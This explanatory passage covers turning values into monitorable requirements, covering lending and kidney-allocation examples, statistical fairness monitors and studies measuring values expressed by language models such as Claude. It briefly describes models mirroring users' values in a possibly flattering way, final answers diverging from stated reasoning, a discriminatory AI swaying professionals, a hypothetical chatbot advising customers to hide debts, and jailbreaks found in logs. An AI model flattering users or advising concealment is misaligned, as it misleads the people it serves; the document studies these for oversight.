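Aler Tubella and colleagues don't argue that these norms are the best ones. Their point is that once a bank has written its interpretation down, others can see it and object. There is plenty to object to in these three. The rule for similar customers, for example, breaks down if a bank applies it strictly. If an applicant who earns $3,000 a month gets a mortgage, so must a similar applicant who earns $2,900, and then one who earns $2,800, and so on down the scale. With enough applicants, everyone in an age bracket who wants a similar loan would have to get the same decision. The rule is more useful as a way to find pairs of decisions that need an explanation. (The next section covers formulas for fairness between groups.)

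The privacy rule conflicts with the lender's concern for hardship, because tax records don't explain why someone missed two payments. The rule would keep the bereavement letter out of the file if applied strictly. The lender could limit what it demands from applicants but let them volunteer more, though this helps only those who know a letter might make a difference.

For hardship, the lender's own path might look like this:

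- The value is consideration for people in hardship.
- The norm is that a temporary misfortune shouldn't by itself cost someone a loan once it has passed.
- The requirement is that if a file contains proof of a death in the household up to six months before a missed payment, the system may not refuse the loan until an officer has reviewed it.

A monitor can check this requirement every day. If 40 such files arrive in a month and the system refuses three of them without review, the lender has met the requirement in 92.5% of cases and knows which three applicants to contact. But the requirement is much narrower than the value, so the lender could meet it in every case and still neglect most of the hardship among its applicants. It counts only a death in the household as misfortune, which leaves out illness and eviction. It also accepts only a certificate as proof, which leaves out people who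 were too distressed to send one.

Aler Tubella and colleagues left the technical implementation of a glass box to later work, so their paper doesn't show how well such monitoring works in practice. Checking inputs and outputs also can't reveal why a system stayed within its limits. The wolf program would have passed such a check as long as the test photos resembled those it had learned from, so the changed-fact test is still useful after everyday monitoring begins.

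### What kidney patients' waiting time stands for

Some meaning is lost even when people agree on which facts matter, because they can care about the same fact for different reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should get a donated kidney. Participants discussed which facts about patients were relevant, then explained their reasoning as they chose between two patients in each of three comparisons.

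Most participants thought that time on the waiting list mattered, but for different reasons. Some saw a long wait as a sign of urgent need, some saw it as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others thought it fair that whoever had waited longest should go first. These views lead to different rules, and a requirement only to "give priority to longer waits" hides the disagreement. Several participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the researchers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. For someone who cares about fairness in the queue, a patient who has waited three years should have priority over one who has waited one year, just as a patient who has waited eight should have priority over one who has waited six.

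People also reached the same decision for different reasons. In one comparison, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A, one mainly because of the dependant and another because A had waited longer. A program given only their choices would record agreement. But if B had been waiting longer, the second participant would presumably have chosen B, while the first might still have chosen A.

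Many systems that imitate moral judgments give each fact a fixed weight and add up the results, but the interviews show that this can misrepresent people's views. One participant thought that having any dependants mattered a great deal, but saw no real difference between one child losing a parent and two. A fixed weight per dependant can't express this view, because it would have to be above zero to separate a patient with one dependant from a patient with none, and zero to treat one dependant the same as two. Two other participants counted children only if they were young or the patient was, so the weight of one fact depended on another. Half the participants used thresholds or other rules that simple weights don't capture.

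Rules with thresholds and exceptions would fit these views better, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that anyone could write enough of them to cover every case. They recommend modelling each person's moral reasoning. That could work for a tool that advises one person, but a hospital or lender needs one policy for everybody, so it still has to choose among the views.

Interviews with twenty lay people can't show how common each view is, and people discussing imaginary cases may reason differently from doctors making real decisions. But the interviews do show that, to write a good requirement, the lender should ask people why facts matter as well as which ones do. If missed payments matter because they predict future ones, the bereaved applicant's record of paying on time since then should count heavily. If they matter because they break a promise, the lender has to ask whether the applicant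 was to blame.

### When people disagree about the values

Even careful people acting in good faith can disagree about what a value requires. Baum and colleagues, writing about AI agents (covered in a later section), conclude that a written statement of the reasons a system should follow has to be open to challenge and revision, and should make clear where its writers were unsure. In the kidney interviews, six of the 20 participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments, and four changed their minds during the conversation.

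A monitor can show how much a disagreement matters in practice. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that the same system can be checked against several interpretations of a value. Suppose some of the lender's managers want to make allowances for six months after a death and others for 12. The lender can check a month's decisions against both rules. If only two refusals comply with the six-month rule but break the 12-month one, the managers can discuss those two files, but if 60 do, they need to agree on a policy.

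But more discussion won't always produce an answer. Kozlovski argues that the reasons for and against two options often make neither one better, but don't make them exactly equal either. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Scoring each reason would always produce a winner or a tie, but the scores might be falsely precise, since no unit measures both a love of music and a secure income.

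Kozlovski discusses several ways to deal with such cases:

- A system could recognise them and pass them to a person. This keeps a human responsible for the choice, but if such cases are common, it could overwhelm the staff. The lender's three officers can read only 2,160 files a month.
- An organisation could pick one reasonable interpretation and apply it to everyone. Six months and nine months may be equally defensible as limits for the lender's bereavement rule, but using one of them throughout at least treats applicants alike.
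- A person could commit to one option and so make it the right one for them, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes. This suits a choice of career better than a lending decision, where the person making the commitment isn't the one who has to live with the result.

Kozlovski leaves open which of these would work in AI systems. For the lender, a fixed interpretation seems best for routine matters such as time limits, because applicants can learn the rule and challenge it. Officers' time is better spent on files where the reasons conflict in ways that no rule covers.

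### Values that change and proxies that fail

A requirement can become outdated while a monitor still shows full compliance. Suppose the lender's rule covers the death of a husband or wife. Over time, its managers and customers come to think that unmarried partners deserve the same consideration. The system still sends every widowed customer's file to an officer, so the compliance figure stays at 100%, even though the rule no longer fully reflects the lender's values. The monitor can't detect this change because it compares decisions with the requirement, not with what people currently believe.

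A requirement can stop serving its intended value when conditions change, even if the value itself stays the same. Aler Tubella and colleagues give the example of a cap on mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate, meant to keep the price of a loan fair. When the central bank's rate is 4%, the cap is 6%, but if the rate falls to zero, the bank can't charge any interest. They also consider a cap of two percentage points above the central bank's rate, but worry that it might be too loose to guarantee much fairness. The two caps are identical when the central bank's rate is 4%. At 1%, the first cap is 1.5% and the second is 3%, while at 8% they are 12% and 10%. A bank that chose between them when the rate was near 4% would have seen little difference, so it should test a requirement under unusual conditions before relying on it.

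Waiting time for a kidney could fail as a proxy in the same way. If better dialysis let patients live safely for decades, a long wait would no longer indicate urgent need. People who counted waiting time as a sign of urgency would have a reason to drop it, but those who counted it as a matter of fairness would not. A hospital that had recorded the rule without the reason for it wouldn't know whether to change it.

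People can also undermine a proxy by responding to it. If applicants learned that a bereavement letter prevents an automatic refusal, some might send false ones. If managers rewarded officers for reviewing bereavement files quickly, officers might open each one and confirm the refusal without reading the letter. The share of these files reviewed by an officer would then stay high even though nobody was considering the applicants' circumstances.

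To catch such failures, the lender can record the value each requirement serves, the conditions it assumes and the person who has to review it. For the interest cap, the record might state that the formula assumes a central bank rate between 2% and 6%, and that the credit manager must reconsider it if the rate leaves that range. The lender can also check directly whether meeting a requirement serves its value. Every few months, it could take 50 refusals that met the hardship requirement and ask people who didn't write the rule, including some former applicants, whether the lender had shown proper consideration. If they thought it hadn't in 15 of the 50 cases, the lender would have to rewrite the requirement, however good its compliance figures were.

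## Monitoring fairness while a system is in use

Fairness between groups has the most developed monitors of any moral consideration, partly because a program can compare approval rates much more easily than it can recognise hardship. These monitors keep a running estimate, with a margin of error, of how differently a system treats two groups. The lender still has to turn the norm of fairness into a requirement, as it did for hardship, by choosing which difference to measure.

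### Two ways to measure a gap

Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two ethnic groups. Each month the system approves 62% of the 6,000 applicants in group A (3,720 people) and 55% of the 4,000 in group B (2,200 people).

Demographic parity compares the two approval rates. It holds if this difference is zero:

**P(approved | A) − P(approved | B)**

Here P(approved | A) is the probability that the system approves an applicant from group A. The lender's gap is 7 percentage points. Some people divide the rates instead, which gives 89%. This ratio would pass the 80% minimum in the earlier hiring example, so even the choice between subtracting and dividing can affect whether a system passes.

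Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among people who would repay:

**P(approved | A, would repay) − P(approved | B, would repay)**

The equal opportunity criterion suits someone who accepts different overall approval rates as long as creditworthy people in both groups have the same chance of a loan. A stricter criterion, equalised odds, also requires equal approval rates among people who would not repay.

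### How the estimate changes with each decision

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that need no access to a system's inner workings. They read a stream of events, such as an applicant's group followed by the decision, and update their estimate of fairness after each one. A simple version for demographic parity at the lender works as follows.

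1. **Observe.** The monitor reads the next applicant's group and the decision, for example "group B, approved".
2. **Update the group's approval rate.** After t applicants from a group, the new rate is R(t) = [(t − 1) × R(t − 1) + x] / t, where x is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. If the system approved 55 of the first 100 applicants in group B, one more approval raises the rate from 55% to about 55.4%. The monitor has to store only the latest rate and the count.
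3. **Update the gap.** It subtracts one group's rate from the other's.
4. **Add a margin of error.** Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a margin of √[ln(2/δ) / 2t] for each rate, where δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than that.

To be 95% confident in both rates together, the lender can accept a 2.5% chance of error for each group. After a week, with 1,500 and 1,000 applicants, the margins are 3.8 and 4.7 points. They add up to about 8.5 points, so the gap could be anywhere from −1.5 to 15.5 points, a range that includes zero. After a month, the combined margin falls to about 4.25 points and the range narrows to 2.7 to 11.3, which excludes zero.

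The lender knows the exact gap among the decisions it has already made, so the uncertainty is about the system's underlying tendency. Hoeffding's margin is also conservative, because it holds for any approval rate and any number of applicants. The usual textbook approximation would give a margin of about 3.9 points after a week, which is already small enough to rule out a gap of zero.

Both calculations assume that the approval rates stay the same and that one decision doesn't affect the next. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a process that violates these assumptions by switching between two opposite biases and staying with each for a long time. The biases cancel out in the long run, but a simple monitor would report a lasting bias with high confidence. The lender could have this problem if seasonal workers from one group all applied in January.

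In simulations of lending and college admissions, Henzinger and colleagues' monitors took 13 to 54 microseconds per update on a 2017 laptop. Their more general monitor, for systems with a hidden, changing internal state, was also fast but needed far more data. In a lending simulation with 171 hidden states, it would have needed about a trillion observations to estimate demographic parity to within 10 points, and the lender would take more than eight million years to process that many applications. Henzinger and colleagues attribute much of this data requirement to a pessimistic assumption about how slowly the system changes, and think better estimates would help substantially.

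### Why frequent checks cause false alarms

Hoeffding's margin gives 95% confidence for a single check whose timing is fixed in advance. But a lender with a running estimate will look at it every day, and may raise the alarm as soon as the range excludes zero. Statisticians call this "peeking", and each look is another chance of a false alarm. If 12 separate monthly checks each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. Daily checks of a running estimate reuse earlier data, so the risk rises more slowly. But Henzinger and colleagues prove that a monitor using Hoeffding's margin on a fair coin is certain to exclude the true value at some point if it runs forever.

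A time-uniform confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of ranges wide enough that, with 95% probability, every one of them contains the true value, however often anyone looks. Cano and colleagues give this margin for each group's rate:

**√{1.1 × [2 ln(π ln(t)/√6) + ln(2/δ)] / t}**

The extra term, which accounts for the repeated checks, grows very slowly with the number of applicants t. The table shows the resulting uncertainty in the lender's gap.

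| Data collected | One check, planned in advance | Any number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| One week | ±8.5 points | ±17.9 points |
| One month | ±4.25 points | ±9.1 points |
| Two months | ±3.0 points | ±6.5 points |

If the approval rates stayed at 62% and 55%, a lender that checked constantly could rule out a gap of zero in the seventh week. A less conservative formula would let it do so sooner.

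*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) offers a different way to check continuously, in which an imaginary sceptic starts with €1 and bets that the system is unfair. The lender could pair each applicant from group B with one from group A, and have the sceptic stake, say, 14% of their money on each pair. The sceptic's money grows by 14% if the system approves only the applicant from A, shrinks by 14% if it approves only the applicant from B, and stays the same if both get the same decision.

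If the system approves both groups equally often, these bets break even on average, and the chance that the sceptic ever reaches €20 is at most 5%. The lender can therefore raise the alarm at €20 no matter how often it has checked the results. With a true gap of 7 points, a sceptic who knew the best stake would need about 600 pairs on average, which is less than a week's applications. In practice, the sceptic has to estimate the best stake from earlier results, so the test takes longer. The test can detect a gap but doesn't directly measure its size.

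With enough data, any of these methods will detect a gap too small to matter. Chugg and colleagues extend their test to check whether the gap exceeds a set tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) also uses a tolerance, for auditors who can see only some of a system's output and want to send it as few test cases as possible. If the lender tolerated a gap of up to 5 points, its range of 2.7 to 11.3 after a month wouldn't show whether the gap exceeded that limit. With a single planned check, the lender would need about four and a half months of data to show that a 7-point gap was above 5.

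### Writing a fairness check in one line

Someone has to turn the chosen formula into a working program. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *FairMon*, present a tool that makes this easier. Users write requirements in RTLola, a language for monitoring streams of data, to which the researchers added operators for probabilities. The lender could write a demographic parity check with a 5-point tolerance like this:

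`trigger abs(approved.prob(given: group_a) - approved.prob(given: group_b)) > 0.05`

FairMon recalculates the two probabilities as decisions arrive, plots them and marks each violation with a red bar. A user can limit the calculation to a recent period, such as the past 30 days.

Baumeister and colleagues tested FairMon on records from COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* sentencing case. The new operators shortened one part of an equalised-odds check from 30 lines to 13. They also connected FairMon to an EU database in which large online platforms report their moderation decisions. Filtering out irrelevant records cut the loading time for one day of Instagram data by 93%.

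Baumeister and colleagues examined the Google Play Store's decisions for December 2025 and found that software alone handled more than 90% of the moderated content in Italian and English throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but approached 100% at weekends. They suggest that a shortage of moderators who speak some of the languages may explain the differences. The data can't confirm this, but a regulator who saw the pattern could ask Google whether it has such a shortage.

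The researchers didn't test whether FairMon helps anyone notice or correct unfair treatment sooner. Its alarms also rely on estimates without a margin of error. If the lender's system approved exactly 60% of both groups, and the lender checked each day's 500 decisions separately, chance alone would produce a gap above 5 percentage points on about a quarter of days. Users can reduce this noise by blending the data with a prior estimate. For example, if the prior is 60% with a weight of 100 applicants, three refusals at the start of the month lower the estimate only to about 58%. This steadies the figures but doesn't limit the rate of false alarms, so the lender should combine the tool with a confidence sequence.

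### Comparing an applicant with an invented one

A gap between groups doesn't show whether the lender treated any particular farm worker unfairly. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) propose a monitor for single cases, based on the idea that a system should treat similar people similarly. The monitor automates part of the changed-fact test by searching for a change that makes a suspicious difference to the outcome.

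People first have to define how to measure the difference between two applicants and between two results, and how far apart the results may be for applicants who differ by a given amount. When a real application arrives, the monitor invents slightly different applicants, runs them through the system and looks for the one whose result is hardest to justify. For each pair it calculates a fairness score:

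**fairness score = (allowed difference − actual difference) / allowed difference**

Suppose the lender's system scores the farm worker 48 out of 100 but gives 63 to an invented applicant who is identical except for being paid in ten months of the year instead of nine. If the lender allows a 5-point difference for one month's pay, the 15-point gap gives a fairness score of (5 − 15)/5 = −2. Any negative fairness score alerts the officer, who also sees the invented applicant.

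Biewer and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an imaginary university, where it flags three of 4,096 applicants to a doctoral programme:

- Alexa has a low score and faces rejection. Her invented counterpart scores much higher, although the only difference is a university ranked one place below hers. The reviewer discovers that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the counterpart's, and suspects racial discrimination.
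- John has an average score, but his counterpart scores much lower. After reading his weak record, the reviewer concludes that the system was too generous and rejects him.
- Eugene has a top score and his counterpart an average one. The reviewer thinks Eugene's score is too high, but he would advance either way.

The alert therefore shows that two results don't fit together, and the reviewer has to work out which one is wrong. There may also be a good reason for the difference, or the invented applicant may be someone who could never exist. Biewer and colleagues prefer such false alarms to missed cases, but the lender's officers have limited time to review alerts.

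The monitor can also miss unfair cases, because it searches only until its time runs out. A file without an alert may therefore still be unfair, and officers who assume it is fair might check it less carefully. Biewer and colleagues call their university scenario a toy example and don't claim that the monitor is ready for real use. Nobody has settled how to measure the difference between two people, and a lender that set the allowed differences too high would never see an alert.

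### Information the lender doesn't have

Monitoring fairness by group requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and many applicants would rather not say. The resulting error can be large. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 applicants in group B don't state their ethnicity, and the system approves 40% of them, compared with 60% of the other 3,000. The group's true approval rate is 55%, but the rate calculated from those who answered is 60%. Compared with a group approved at 62%, the measured gap is 2 points instead of 7. The margin of error doesn't account for this because it covers only chance, and adding more applicants with the same pattern of missing answers wouldn't correct it.

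Collecting the information also creates a privacy risk. The lender can keep the information in a separate database that the monitor reads but the decision system and the officers don't. Biewer and colleagues suggest something similar for their single-case monitor. An organisation could log the monitor's alerts and check later whether they fall mostly on one group, without showing anyone's group to the system or the reviewer.

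Equal opportunity is harder to monitor because it depends on who would repay. The lender learns this late for borrowers and never for the 4,080 people it refuses each month. Studies often make assumptions that remove this problem. For example, in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) assume that the monitor sees each repayment or default at the same time as the decision, though they acknowledge that in practice it may come later. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. Some would default, which would lose the lender money and harm those borrowers too.

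### Criteria that can't all hold

Even with perfect information, the lender might be unable to satisfy every fairness criterion. Suppose it knew that 84% of applicants in group A and 70% in group B would repay. The table shows one way the approval rates of 62% and 55% could arise.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Would repay | 5,040 | 2,800 |
| Approved among those who would repay | 3,528 (70%) | 1,960 (70%) |
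| Approved among those who would not | 192 (20%) | 240 (20%) |
| Approved in total | 3,720 (62%) | 2,200 (55%) |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 94.8% | 89.1% |

Equal opportunity and equalised odds both hold exactly, but demographic parity fails by 7 percentage points. Someone in group B could complain that the system approves a smaller share of their group, and someone in group A could reply that, under the same decisions, approved applicants in group B default about twice as often, so the lender must be applying a lower standard to them.

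Let g be the approval rate among people who would repay, d the rate among those who would not, and r the share of a group who would repay. The group's approval rate is then d + (g − d)r. If g and d are the same for both groups, the gap between their approval rates is (g − d) times the difference in r, which here is 0.5 × 14 points = 7 points. The gap disappears only if the same share of each group would repay or if g equals d, which would make the system no better than a lottery at choosing borrowers.

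The lender could satisfy demographic parity and equal opportunity together by approving 280 more people in group B who would not repay. That would break equalised odds and leave 280 people with debts they can't pay. It therefore has to decide which criterion matters most for loans, and no monitor can make that choice. (Not every refusal of someone who would have repaid counts among the lender's 200 monthly errors.)

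Satisfying a fairness criterion today can also increase inequality later. Henzinger and colleagues (2023) describe a bank that meets equal opportunity but approves many people in a disadvantaged group who then default, which lowers the group's average credit score. Their monitor tracks the difference between the groups' average scores instead of approvals. If each repayment raised a borrower's score by one point and each default lowered it by one, the decisions in the table would raise the average by 0.56 points among that month's applicants in group A and 0.43 in group B. The gap between the groups' average scores would widen even though the decisions met equal opportunity exactly. To use this monitor, the lender would have to know how repayments and defaults change credit scores.

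### What a gap does and doesn't prove

If the confidence interval for the gap excludes zero, that is good evidence that the system approves the groups at different rates. It doesn't show why the rates differ, or that the difference is unfair. For example, the system might approve 80% of applicants with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes, whatever their group. If 55% of group A and 37.5% of group B have high incomes, the approval rates will be 62% for group A and 55% for group B.

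Chugg and colleagues' test can also check conditional parity, which compares people who are alike in "legitimate factors" such as income. In this example, the conditional gap is zero. But someone has to decide which factors are legitimate. If the system counts only year-round pay as stable income, and most seasonal workers belong to group B, then comparing people whose incomes it rates as equally stable would hide the problem.

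The absence of a gap doesn't prove fairness either. The system could refuse nearly all farm workers in group B and keep the group's overall approval rate up by approving its other members too easily. The lender should also monitor smaller groups for this reason, although their margins of error are wider. Using the same method as before, a group of 400 applicants a month has a margin of almost 7 points for its approval rate alone.

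The lender should also run the monitor on both the system's recommendations and the final decisions after review. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a discriminatory AI changed whom professionals chose even though they rejected much of its advice, so an officer's review can widen a gap as well as narrow it.

Programs called shields could close the gap automatically by changing some of the system's decisions during use to keep a fairness measure within limits. They are still rare, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) cites only one earlier work that enforces fairness this way. To equalise the lender's approval rates, a shield would have to approve 280 more applicants in group B each month or refuse 420 more in group A. If the gap came from misread seasonal contracts, the shield could close it by approving other people in group B, but the farm workers would still be refused.

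## Monitoring the values that language models express

A program can compare approval rates because every loan decision is either an approval or a refusal. A language model answers in free text, so someone first has to decide what to count. Suppose the lender adds a language-model chatbot that has 10,000 customer conversations a month. One customer asks whether to borrow €20,000 for a wedding. The chatbot could emphasise the couple's freedom to decide, warn them about debt or just explain how to apply. Each reply could be accurate and still influence the customer differently.

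### Turning conversations into value words

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, measured such differences in conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question. They judge this influence from the text and make no claim about the model's internal workings.

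1. **Sample.** They drew 700,000 random conversations from one week in February 2025. A language model discarded those that mainly called for facts, which left 308,210.
2. **Extract.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and named the values in the assistant's replies, using one to four words for each. If a user complains about their role at work and Claude suggests reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". For users, the model listed only values they stated outright. No person read these conversations, and the software dropped any label that came from only one or a few of them.
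3. **Validate.** Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 separate conversations that users had submitted as feedback.
4. **Cluster.** Software sorted the 3,307 different values by similarity into 266 groups, and these into five broad ones: practical, epistemic (concerning knowledge), social, protective and personal.
5. **Compare.** A chi-square analysis identified values that were unusually common in certain tasks.

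The comparison uses this formula:

**residual = (observed − expected) / √[expected × (1 − value's share) × (1 − task's share)]**

Suppose a value appears in 1% of all conversations, and 2,000 conversations ask for relationship advice. If the value were unrelated to asking for relationship advice, it would appear in about 20 of the 2,000. If it appears in 90, the residual is about 16, far above the threshold of 4.33 that Huang and colleagues set to allow for their many comparisons.

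The values Claude expressed most often were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9%) and "transparency" (17.4%). Most of the top ten describe good service more than morality. Other values depended on the task, such as "healthy boundaries" in relationship advice. Claude supported users' values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in 5.4%. In most of the rest, users expressed no clear values. When Claude resisted strongly, the user had usually asked for harmful content.

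### What the 98.8% figure measures

Huang and colleagues report that the extracted values matched human judgment in 79 of 80 conversations (98.8%). Reviewers thought of the values they would have named, then checked whether the model's list covered them and whether its reasoning was sensible. Because reviewers could already see the list, the figure measures how often they approved it, and seeing it may have made them more willing to do so. It doesn't measure how often a person working alone would produce the same list.

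With only 80 conversations, the true approval rate could plausibly be as low as 93%. Huang and colleagues also didn't test whether reviewers agreed with one another, and some cases have no obvious answer. If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, "religious devotion" shapes the text, but it's unclear whether to count it as Claude's value or the user's.

### Comparing models and languages

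In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* applied a similar method to 309,815 conversations, split equally across three newer models and 20 languages. The researchers merged the original values into 339 and looked for ones that tended to occur together, which produced four scales, including deference versus caution and warmth versus rigor.

Opus 4.7 scored 0.24 standard deviations towards caution, and Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow bell curves, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. Differences between languages may matter more to individual users. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of its quality because Claude is warmer in Hindi and more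 rigorous in Russian.

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the researchers control for task, topic and the user's values. A lender that tracked only these scales would miss most of the differences between conversations. Anthropic proposes measuring a model's value profile before and after release to catch unexpected changes, but hasn't yet studied how the differences affect users.

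### Drift within a conversation

A chatbot's values can change as a user keeps pressing it. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, measured this in ten-turn conversations between three open models and another model playing the user. Each scenario pitted two defensible values against each other, such as self-direction (independence) and security. In some conversations, the researchers steered the assistant towards one value and the simulated user towards the other.

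They trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from a model's internal activity how strongly it represents each value. After each turn, they converted the two estimates to standard deviations from the probe's average and subtracted one from the other:

**A(t) = z(self-direction, t) − z(security, t)**

A positive A means the model leans towards self-direction at turn t. Net drift is the change from the first turn to the last:

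**net drift = A(10) − A(1)**

In one condition, Qwen3-14B was instructed to favour self-direction while the user argued for security. A started at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there, so net drift was −1.96. If the last nine turns averaged 0.25, the average for the whole conversation would be about 0.44. A monitor that reported only this average would show a lean towards self-direction, but not that the lean had nearly disappeared after one reply.

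When the assistant and user pushed towards opposing values, the value that the model favoured without steering prevailed in 39 of 48 comparisons. The lender should therefore test whether the model still follows an instruction to be cautious after ten messages from a customer who wants a bigger loan.

The results are tentative because the users were simulated and nobody checked the probe against human judgments of the conversations. A change in A also doesn't show which of the two values rose or fell. The probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which a lender that rents a model online usually lacks. Such a lender would have to rate the model's replies turn by turn instead.

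### Drift during training

A model's values can also change when its developer trains it further. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of models at intervals during training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o classified the answers as supporting, neutral or opposing, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of the 100 classifications they checked. The researchers defined drift magnitude as the change in a stance's average probability between two copies.

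Most of the change in expressed values came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Training a small Llama model on real chatbot conversations raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with nearly all of the increase in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on a set of artificial examples instead made its answers more supportive of immigration. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them political views.

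Preference training, which teaches a model to produce answers that people rate more highly, usually came next and changed the models' values less. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because the preferred and rejected answers in common datasets seldom differ in values. They call the effect minimal, but one method raised support on climate change by 27 points. When they trained models on a dataset they had built from paired answers with opposite stances, some methods shifted the models' values much further.

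The lender can't watch its provider train a model, but it can ask the chatbot the same questions about debt and hardship before and after each update. Comparing the answers detects changes in the model but not in what customers and managers value.

### When reasoning and replies diverge

Asking a chatbot what it values is a poor substitute for reading its replies. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values models state with the values in their replies, using 4,941 situations in which someone needs advice. A model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of ten basic human values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. It then answered the person twice, once directly and once after writing out its reasoning in four steps. Other language models identified the values in each answer.

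The alignment rate measures how well the answers match the stated values, where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3. GPT-4o scored 0.45 when it answered directly and 0.42 when it reasoned first. On a sample of 500 situations, reasoning also lowered the scores of two small open models by about 0.04, but it raised Gemini-3-Flash's by 0.02. Reasoning therefore doesn't reliably bring answers closer to stated values, though the models whose scores fell were either small or from 2024.

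Rakshit and colleagues also measured suppression, the share of cases in which a value appears in the reasoning but not in the final answer. GPT-4o had high suppression for power and achievement, which they see as a failure to express values the model had recognised. But a good adviser may consider a client's ambition and then leave it out of the advice. The alignment rate has a similar weakness, because it counts values the answer doesn't mention as neutral. If the chatbot endorses five values and gives a short answer that mentions two, the other three count as mismatches even though nothing in the answer contradicts them.

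Correcting GPT-4o's final answers worked better than correcting only its reasoning, which barely helped. A program that compared the model's direct answers with its stated values and rewrote the answers raised the alignment rate from 0.45 to 0.58 after two rounds. The program and the final score used the same method to find values, which may have inflated the gain. But in a blind comparison, people also preferred the rewritten answers about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties. The lender therefore has reason to check what the chatbot tells customers even when its reasoning looks sound.

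### Scoring moral reasoning

Reasoning still matters, because a model can reach an acceptable conclusion for bad reasons. *MOREBENCH* (2025) describes a test with 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about them. Its 53 experts, most with doctorates, gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). The size of the weight determines how many points a response earns for meeting a positive criterion or avoiding a negative one.

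In the bereaved loan applicant's case, the lender might award a response 3 points for recognising why the payments were missed, 2 for considering whether the loan is affordable now and 3 for not suggesting that the applicant hide the missed payments. A response that omits affordability but meets the other two criteria scores 6 of 8 points, or 75%, whether or not it recommends the loan.

The test seems to separate reasoning from conclusions fairly well. When experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 dilemmas, the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, which was not a significant difference. On average, the 14 models tested met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations. (The paper's text gives 77.5% and 41.5%, but its results for individual models average to the higher figures.) A chatbot that avoids harmful advice may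 still be poor at helping someone through a hard choice.

A language model did the scoring, and its judgments matched human ones imperfectly (F1, a measure of accuracy, was about 76%). Longer reasoning also had more chances to meet criteria, which may explain why the smallest model in some families scored highest. For closed models, the scorer usually had only a summary of the reasoning. Even after a correction for length, scores for reasoning and final answers were only moderately correlated across models (r = 0.47).

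### Four weaknesses of value measurements

A value label such as "transparency" doesn't describe what a chatbot did. The label could apply to a detailed explanation of a refusal even if the explanation is wrong. Monitors can instead count specific behaviours. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The sample excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not hold for those uses.

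The measuring model can also bias the results. Claude measured Claude in both of Anthropic's studies, and may be biased towards rating its own family's replies as helpful. It can also exaggerate problems. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that if researchers ask Claude to find a fault in every conversation, it will find one. Claude's summaries may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". The lender should give the measuring model a "nothing notable" option and have people label a sample of conversations without seeing the model's answers. Outside researchers can help too. Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, choose their own questions about roughly 250,000 conversations each, although they received only grouped results.

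Models may simply mirror their users. In *Values in the Wild*, Claude expressed the same value as the user in 20.1% of supportive exchanges where the user had expressed one. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell whether this is tact or flattery. The lender could adapt its changed-fact test by sending the same financial details with two messages, one from a customer who values caution and one from a customer who values freedom. The replies may reasonably differ in tone, but they should give the same estimate of what the customer can afford.

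Averages can hide rare but serious cases. If the chatbot told ten customers a month to conceal debts, its overall honesty score would hardly change, and a privacy rule that drops small groups might remove those ten conversations. A separate detector that caught 90% of such cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would find nine of them, along with about 100 false alarms. Someone would have to read the flagged replies to tell the real cases from the false alarms.

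Searching for rare values can still be useful. Huang and colleagues found labels such as "sexual exploitation" and "amorality", most of them in about 0.01% of conversations. The labels led them to possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and they reported these to Anthropic's safety teams.

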